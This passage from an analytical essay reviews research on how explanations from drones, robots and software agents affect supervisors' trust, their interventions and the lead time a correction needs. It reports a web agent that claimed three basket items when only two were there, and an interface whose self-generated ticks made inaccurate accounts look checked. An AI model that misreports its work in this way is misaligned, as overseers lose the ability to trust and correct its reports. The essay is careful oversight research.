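Zhu analysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. There was strong evidence that messages with reasons raised trust more than silence did (a factor of 42), and moderate evidence that messages without reasons did too (7.8). It remained unclear whether the reasons themselves helped (1.3). Camera data from 17 participants also suggested that people checked the robot less when it gave reasons than when it was silent, although the overall comparison of the three sessions was inconclusive.

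The results show that people trusted a robot that kept them informed, but the experiment did not compare advance notice with a later report, because no robot explained itself after acting. In conversation, participants said they turned round more often in the silent session because they had no other way to find out what the robot was doing.

The messages also took time to hear. In a ten-minute session, the difference between 4.2% and 2.5% is about ten seconds of looking. The message with a reason is 25 words long and takes about ten seconds to say. If the robot changed colour at every opportunity, it would talk for more than two minutes to save those ten seconds. The comparison is rough because people can look at the screen while they listen, but several participants called the longer message wordy and unnecessary. The game displayed the level of each resource, so participants could already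 see part of the stated reason.

### When users stop reading

People who receive many needless messages may start to ignore all of them. Zhu's sessions were too short to show much of this effect, and the thesis does not settle how often a robot should explain itself or how the messages affect mental workload.

In the invented drone shift with eight surprises, 27% of the more sensitive detector's messages proved warranted, compared with 55% of the stricter one's. Suppose the supervisor gradually comes to read only that share of each detector's messages.

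| Detector | Surprises it explains | Share of messages read | Surprises the supervisor reads about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 7.2 of 8 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Strict | 4.8 of 8 | 55% | 2.6 |

The strict detector misses more surprises, but supervisors read more explanations when it is used. Real supervisors won't follow this rule exactly, and some will skim every message for a word such as "rescue". Still, an engineer who assumes that people read everything will choose a detector that is too sensitive.

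Users learn little from the tenth repetition of a message, even when the message is warranted. The layer could give the full reason for the first diversion to a fast-growing fire and shorten later explanations to "Drone 3 to Fire 47: growing fast." If a change of wind diverts six drones at once, one message about the wind could replace six about the drones. The layer should still give a full explanation for anything that departs from the familiar pattern, such as a diversion away from people.

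The layer can also look for signs that the supervisor has stopped reading, such as closing a 15-word message after half a second. If that happens repeatedly, the layer should send fewer messages, since louder ones would only add to the interruptions.

### Approving, overruling and redirecting

After seeing the explanation, the user of Myers and Gervasio's system can approve or overrule the decision. In Gervasio and colleagues' drone example, the supervisor can also redirect the team by assigning another drone to the fire.

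Each response requires something different from the system. Approval only confirms the current plan. If the supervisor overrules the turn, the drone needs an alternative, and its previous target may no longer be the best one. Redirection may require a second drone to change its plan, which could surprise whoever is relying on that drone. The display should therefore label each button with its effect, such as "Continue to Group 4" instead of "Reject".

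Users may not be able to change some decisions. Myers and Gervasio distinguish strict policies, which the system may not violate, from soft ones, which it can set aside for something more important. If a strict policy forbids flying with a nearly empty battery, a drone would have to refuse an order to keep flying, and it should explain why.

The user can also respond through movement. *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano et al., 2026) describes a robot that meets a person at one of four places to take an object from them. The robot predicts the person's path for the next 2.5 seconds. If another meeting place would be closer for the robot, it steers partly towards that place as a suggestion. The person accepts by changing course. If they keep going, the robot slows down, asks them to choose between the two places and follows their answer. This reduces the need for speech, but it only works when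 both are moving through the same space, so a drone supervisor at a screen has to use the controls.

### How much lead time a correction needs

Myers and Gervasio set no minimum time between the explanation and the action. Suppose these are realistic times for a supervisor who is doing something else when the message arrives:

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| The message reaches the screen | 1 second |
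| The supervisor notices it | 6 seconds |
| They read 15 words | 4 seconds |
| They check the map and decide | 10 seconds |
| They press a button and the command reaches the drone | 2 seconds |
| The drone works out a new route | 2 seconds |
| Total | 25 seconds |

At 15 metres per second, the drone covers 375 metres in that time, so the supervisor can prevent the turn only if the message goes out at least that far before it. A message sent ten seconds before the turn may keep the supervisor from being surprised, but any correction will arrive after the drone has turned.

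Sometimes news of the growing fire reaches the drone too late for it to give 25 seconds' notice. Suppose Group 4 is 1,500 metres ahead and Group 5 is 1,500 metres to the right. If the drone turns immediately and the supervisor overrules it 25 seconds later, it reaches Group 4 about 28 seconds late. If it flies on while waiting and the supervisor approves the turn, it reaches Group 5 about 28 seconds late. The delays are equal, so the drone should do whatever the supervisor is more likely to want, unless a delay would harm one group more. The fire near Group 5 is growing, which favours turning at once.

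The drone should be more cautious before taking an action it cannot undo. If it drops its only load of water on the wrong fire, refilling might take 20 minutes. Hovering for 25 seconds to let the supervisor object is worthwhile if the chance of an objection is above about 2%, assuming the fire does not become much worse in that time.

### If the user does not answer

The patent application also has no rule for silence. A single rule would not work, because the harm from waiting and the harm from a wrong action vary. Engineers could set different defaults:

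| Situation | Example | What to do without an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system can easily undo the action | Turning towards Group 5 | Go ahead, and let the supervisor send the drone back |
| It cannot undo the action, and waiting does little harm | Dropping the only load of water on a fire far from people | Wait, repeat the message with a sound, then ask another supervisor |
| It cannot undo the action, and waiting is dangerous | Dropping the water on a fire that is about to reach Group 5 | Follow a rule the supervisor set before the mission, and report at once |
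| Any delay could cause a crash | Aborting a rescue because of an engine fire | Act first and explain afterwards |

Software agents can often wait for a reply with little harm. Before deleting a folder or sending a witness statement to the police, an agent should therefore ask the user and treat silence as a no. But if it asks for approval of every file it opens, the user may start to approve requests without reading them, including the request to delete the folder.

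Silence can mean that the supervisor agrees, has not looked at the screen or never received the message. A delivery receipt from the display can rule out a broken link, but it cannot show that anyone read the text. The action log should therefore record "no answer" separately from "approved". Otherwise, investigators might later blame the supervisor for a decision they never saw, and a layer that learns from approvals might learn to treat such actions as acceptable.

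An approval should also expire when the facts behind it change. Suppose the supervisor approves the turn because the fire near Group 5 is growing, and rain then puts the fire out. The drone should send a new message instead of relying on the earlier approval.

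## Whether explanations improve trust and joint work

Myers and Gervasio want the self-reflection layer to improve both trust and collaboration. The two need separate measures, because people can trust a machine more and still work no better with it. A log of approvals doesn't show whether a supervisor trusts the drone, since they may have approved its turn because they were too busy to check it.

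### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. The Trust Perception Scale, for example, has a 20-question version scored out of 100. A questionnaire can cover many aspects of trust, but people can't fill one in during a fire, so they usually answer it before and after the mission. If a supervisor loses trust when the drone turns but regains it before the drone lands, the two scores may be the same. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) add that answers given afterwards may not match what people did.

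A single question repeated during the task, such as "How much do you trust your robot companion now?", picks up such a dip. But researchers cannot tell from one number what the person has stopped trusting, and the question interrupts the task and makes people think about trust.

Some researchers therefore ask about three separate perceptions, which Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, define roughly as follows:

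- *Ability*: the partner has the skills and knowledge that the task requires.
- *Benevolence*: its priorities match the person's, and it takes their welfare into account.
- *Integrity*: it follows principles that the person accepts.

When the drone leaves Group 4, the supervisor may suspect a broken sensor, which is a doubt about the drone's ability, or may think the drone gives too little weight to the people in Group 4, which is a doubt about its benevolence. Some researchers object to using terms like benevolence for machines because a drone has no motives of its own. Kox and colleagues keep these terms because machines increasingly make choices that can go against someone's interests, even if developers set the priorities behind those choices.

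Behaviour can reveal changes that people do not report. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while supervising a small robot that drove across a map. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered certain squares. They could not pause the game and made fewer keystrokes in it while watching the robot, so the researchers used keystrokes to measure how willing people were to leave the robot unwatched. Participants pressed fewer game keys around the time the robot made a mistake, but their questionnaire answers did not differ between trials with and without mistakes.

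Half the participants had heard beforehand that the robot would try to avoid those squares. In the first trials they concentrated more on the game than the others, but by the third trial the difference had disappeared. An explanation may therefore help most while a machine is unfamiliar. Leaving this robot alone may not have been wise, though, since it did enter the squares it was supposed to avoid.

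Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Campagna and colleagues cite research in which people who lacked confidence in a robot moved away from it, and other research in which they froze. Sometimes people rely on a machine only because they have no alternative. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a behavioural measure, such as how often people rely on the robot or comply with it.

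### Measuring joint work

Researchers measure collaboration in several ways, and each can look better for the wrong reason.

| Measure | Example for the drone team | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task score | Number of people rescued | Whether the supervisor contributed anything |
| Time | Minutes until the last rescue | Whether the team saved time by skipping checks |
| Workload | The supervisor's ratings of effort and time pressure | Whether work felt easier because the supervisor stopped checking |
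| Correct interventions | Wrong turns stopped, right turns left alone | The cost of making those decisions |

Correct interventions are the measure closest to SRI's purpose, because SRI lets the user approve or overrule an action. Researchers can count them only if they know which actions were right and the experiment includes some wrong ones, but many experiments on explanations include no wrong actions.

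### Trust after an unexpected action

In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons, Hamdan and Vo tested almost exactly the situation a self-reflection layer is meant for. They showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers used four versions of the explanation in the second debriefing.

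After the robot left its path, people trusted it less and rated its ability, benevolence and integrity lower. They also assigned more of the responsibility to the robot and less to the human. The explanations that best limited the loss of trust gave the robot's reason for leaving the path and showed that it was aware of its surroundings. For the drone, such a message might be "I turned because I detected that the fire near Group 5 was growing". But the participants only watched, and the explanation came after the event, so the experiment does not show whether an earlier message would have prevented the loss of trust.

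*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust during a 20-minute firefighting game. Each of the 38 players searched a building with a robot that helped put out some of the fires. Halfway through, each player called the robot and it did not come. It wrote only "I'm busy" to 19 players and told the other 19 that it could not come yet because it had to help someone out of the building. In both groups it returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same.

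| | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust before the refusal (1–10) | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Share of the fall regained | 51% | 98% |
| Questionnaire before the game | 70.59 | 72.20 |
| Questionnaire after the game | 64.24 | 66.41 |
| Change in the questionnaire score | −6.35 | −5.79 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but players who received it regained almost all their trust by the end, and the difference between the groups' final ratings was significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional response to a refusal may be separate from the judgement that follows. A supervisor who overrules the drone within seconds may therefore be reacting before the explanation takes effect.

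The questionnaire results are much less favourable. Scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, differing by only 0.56 points. Webb and colleagues point out that the fall was significant in the group not given the reason (p = 0.047) but not in the group given it (p = 0.090). However, one result just below the usual threshold and another just above it do not show that the groups differ. Their test also treats the scores before and after the game as if they came from different people.

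The two measures may disagree because their baselines differ. The first questionnaire recorded what players expected of a robot they had not yet used, while the rating before the refusal came after several successful fires. The questionnaire also covers many qualities that a single refusal hardly affects. Scores on the individual questions about integrity and acting as part of the team rose in the group that received the reason and fell in the other group, so the benefit may be limited to those perceptions.

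It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from the reason itself, because the message that gave it was also longer and more considerate than the curt "I'm busy." A third group could have received a polite message with no reason, such as "I can't come right now, but I'll be with you in half a minute," to help separate these effects. Players also could not see the evacuation, so a robot that had made up the same excuse would presumably have regained just as much trust.

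Webb and colleagues suggest that teams may need only "good enough" trust to keep working together, and that aiming for this level could avoid overtrust. By that standard, even a trust score of 6.21 might be enough. Their game could not test this, because players had to call the robot for some fires whether or not they trusted it.

Explaining a deliberate choice can repair less trust than admitting a mistake. In Kox and colleagues' simulated military mission, a partner led the way and warned of danger, but the participant still ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the failure repaired all three perceptions of the partner, while explaining the choice repaired only perceived ability. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners.

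This matters for a self-reflection layer because many of its messages explain choices. A supervisor who reads that the drone left Group 4 to save time may think it competent and still reject its priorities. The explanation is still useful in that case, because the supervisor now knows about a priority they disagree with and can change it. The drone's supervisor may also react less strongly than Kox and colleagues' participants, whose partner had put them personally in danger.

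### Self-assessment without explanation

People can also come to trust a machine that gives no reasons. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this on 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company. Each participant worked with two image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, such as a bird or a truck. Both labelled 80% of the pictures correctly, but one was much better at predicting its own errors.

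The weaker version used the probability that the classifier assigned to its own label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The better version had a second neural network, which the researchers had trained to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for incorrect ones. For each of 50 pictures, the experiment went like this:

1. The classifier stated whether it needed assistance.
2. The participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture instead.
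3. The screen showed the classifier's label and its confidence.
4. The participant rated their overall trust in the classifier so far.

Eight people took part in the first round and eight in the second, which used a different method to decide when to ask for help. Trust was about 34% higher with the better version in the first round and 52% higher in the second. Warmsley and colleagues report overall gains of about 40% in trust and 5% in team performance.

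| First round, average per 50 pictures | Weaker self-assessment | Better self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels that the person needlessly took over | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The whole five-point gain in accuracy came from participants catching 2.38 more of the classifier's mistakes with the better version. A classifier with 80% accuracy gets ten of the 50 pictures wrong. Participants missed about half of these with the weaker version and about a quarter with the better one.

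Neither classifier gave a reason for its label, so none of this is evidence that explanations help. Warmsley and colleagues also distinguish self-assessment from explanation, noting that explanations help people understand the reasoning behind a decision whether or not it is correct. For example, a drone assesses itself when it reports "40% sure that this fire is growing" and explains its action when it reports "turning because this fire is growing." In SRI's terms, the classifier's request for help primes the user, while the self-reflection layer is mainly meant to reconcile. An experiment to separate the two effects would need four groups, in which the system reports only its doubt, only its reasons, both or neither.

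The result does show that signals of doubt have to be accurate. Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one in which seeing a classifier's raw probabilities did not increase people's trust in it. However, the 16 participants in the new experiment all had experience with AI and worked for the company, which has applied for a patent on the method. The pictures were clear photographs of single objects, so people could label them easily. A supervisor often cannot tell whether the drone is right by looking at the same scene.

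### Effects on joint work

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared four ways for a robot to give explanations during a simulated search and rescue. The 60 participants watched the robot's video feed as it searched a partly collapsed building in the game Minecraft. They marked victims and structural changes on a paper map and exchanged text messages with the robot, which a trained researcher secretly controlled. Each participant completed two 20-minute missions, and in both the robot left its planned route because of blocked paths and new openings.

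In one group, the robot explained every departure from the plan without being asked, and in another, it explained them only on request. A third group also got explanations on request, but first did a training exercise in which they had to start the conversation. In the fourth group, the robot sent status updates but never explained itself.

The four groups did not differ significantly in the number of victims they located, the accuracy of their maps, their workload or their trust. In one pairwise comparison, people who always received explanations had more accurate maps than those who had practised asking (p = 0.020). This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not correct for comparing several pairs, and the overall test for map accuracy was not significant (p = 0.136).

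Chiou and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of an effect. Participants could often see the blocked path on the video feed before they needed an explanation. The robot's goals matched theirs, so they had little reason to doubt its motives. They were busy, with an average workload of 24.5 out of 30, and worked with the robot for less than an hour. The robot's detours would have set off SRI's trigger for a change of plan, but often not its trigger for information the user lacks. The drone's turn sets off both, so an explanation has more to add.

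The groups also differed in their experience with Minecraft, which could have hidden a benefit. People who always received explanations had the least experience, averaging 3.27 on a scale from 0 to 7, while those who received them on request averaged 5.73. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a small effect.

In pilot tests, most participants who could request explanations never did, so the researchers added the training exercise. The training led people to ask more questions about the robot's location and status, but not about its reasons, and it did not improve their results. This supports SRI's decision to offer explanations without being asked, even though the main experiment found no clear advantage in always explaining.

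There is better evidence that explanations help people deal with faults. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das and colleagues showed 70 non-experts simulations of a robot that failed to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter. Participants had to identify the cause of each failure and suggest a remedy, so the study tested whether they could choose correct interventions. Each person first judged six failures without help, then 12 more with either one of four types of explanation or none.

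Context, such as the object being hidden from view, clearly helped people identify causes. It also helped them find remedies compared with no explanation, although the overall effect on remedies was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network generated explanations for failures in an office it had not seen in training. People identified causes about as well with these as with explanations written by the researchers. The advantage over no explanation was clear for causes (p < 0.001) but less certain for remedies (p = 0.060). Finding the right remedy evidently takes more than knowing the cause. Participants did not have to carry out repairs, and the researchers excluded people who had judged every failure correctly without help. The benefit therefore applies to people who need help, and to failures rather than to correct but surprising actions.

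A better display can help people find out what a software agent did. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered questions about an agent's recorded work. With the new interface they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The questions were about what the agent had done, which is easier to judge than whether its work is correct.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied that harder task with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. They ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants found the agent's list of steps long and tiring to read, and missed small errors that mattered. For example, one participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent reported adding three items to the basket,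 and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed reasonable. They found the most errors with a list of what a correct answer required.

The final study combined the best elements in a new interface. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

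| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants using the ordinary interface accepted 22 of the 24 correct answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones. With the new interface, they accepted all 24 correct answers and 11 of the wrong ones. They found no more errors than before, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right.

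The green ticks may be partly responsible. They reflected the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick, and an inaccurate account looked as if someone had checked it. With so few participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain, but the result is a reason for caution about any layer that presents an agent's reasons more clearly without testing them.

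### More trust or better-placed trust

Suppose a drone team takes 100 surprising actions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and the supervisor can accept or overrule each one. A sceptical supervisor accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong actions. Smooth explanations persuade a second supervisor to accept 95% of the right actions and 90% of the wrong ones. A third supervisor gets enough information to accept 95% of the right actions but only 20% of the wrong ones.

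If *q* is the share of actions that are right, *a* the share of right actions that the supervisor accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones, then:

share of good decisions = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

| Supervisor | Actions accepted | Right actions overruled | Wrong actions accepted | Good decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 60 | 36 | 6 | 58 |
| Persuaded | 94.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 86.5 |
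| Informed | 87.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 93.5 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The persuaded supervisor makes seven more bad decisions than the informed one, but would look better if the aim were simply more trust, because they accept more actions. They also do slightly worse than someone who accepts everything without reading it, so reading the explanations was not worth the time.

The consequences also depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the earlier examples, overruling a correct turn delayed the drone by about 28 seconds, while dropping its water on the wrong fire caused a 20-minute delay, roughly 40 times as long. If accepting a wrong action were always 40 times as harmful as overruling a right one, the sceptical supervisor's mistakes would cause 276 units of harm (36 + 6 × 40), the persuaded supervisor's 364.5 and the informed supervisor's 84.5. The persuaded supervisor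 does more harm than the sceptical one once accepting a wrong action is more than 10.5 times as harmful as overruling a right one.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance. They would judge success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, and they warn that a fluent rationale may increase acceptance without identifying what a recommendation was based on. On this view, Myers and Gervasio are wrong to aim for improved trust, because a persuasive but uninformative layer could achieve it.

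SRI can reasonably reply that Gervasio and colleagues were concerned about "perceived faulty behavior", meaning correct actions that look like mistakes. If people distrust such actions without good reason, then more trust is also better-calibrated trust. The example supports this when all mistakes are equally bad. The informed supervisor makes 35.5 more good decisions than the sceptical one, and 31.5 of them come from leaving correct actions alone.

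But the reply only works if the system is usually right and its mistakes are not too harmful. If wrong actions are 40 times as harmful, catching them accounts for more than four-fifths of the informed supervisor's advantage. If fewer than about 46 of the 100 actions are right, the persuaded supervisor makes more bad decisions than the sceptical one even when all mistakes are equally bad.

Matching trust to the system's average reliability isn't enough either. A supervisor who accepts 90% of the actions at random has the right amount of trust overall but makes only 82 good decisions. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* recommends calibrating trust in a robot's separate functions as well as in the whole robot. A supervisor might learn to trust the drone's navigation but check its readings in thick smoke.

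What matters most is the gap between how often people accept right actions and how often they accept wrong ones. The results from HRL's first round and from the web agent make it possible to calculate this gap:

| Experiment | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, weaker self-assessment | 77% | 48% | 29 points |
| Classifier, better self-assessment | 90% | 24% | 66 points |
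| Web agent, ordinary interface | 92% | 46% | 46 points |
| Web agent, new interface | 100% | 46% | 54 points |

Better self-assessment made people accept more right labels and fewer wrong ones, so the rise in trust was justified. The web agent's new interface increased acceptance only of right answers, and by just two. The other trust experiments are less able to show whether explanations informed people or merely persuaded them. Webb and colleagues' robot had a good reason to refuse, and Chiou and colleagues designed theirs to make no mistakes. In LeMasurier and colleagues' videos, people trusted the robot more when it announced its failures, but they had no decisions to accept or overrule.

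An explanation can widen the gap only if it helps the supervisor tell right actions from wrong ones, for example by linking to a second camera's view of the fire near Group 5.
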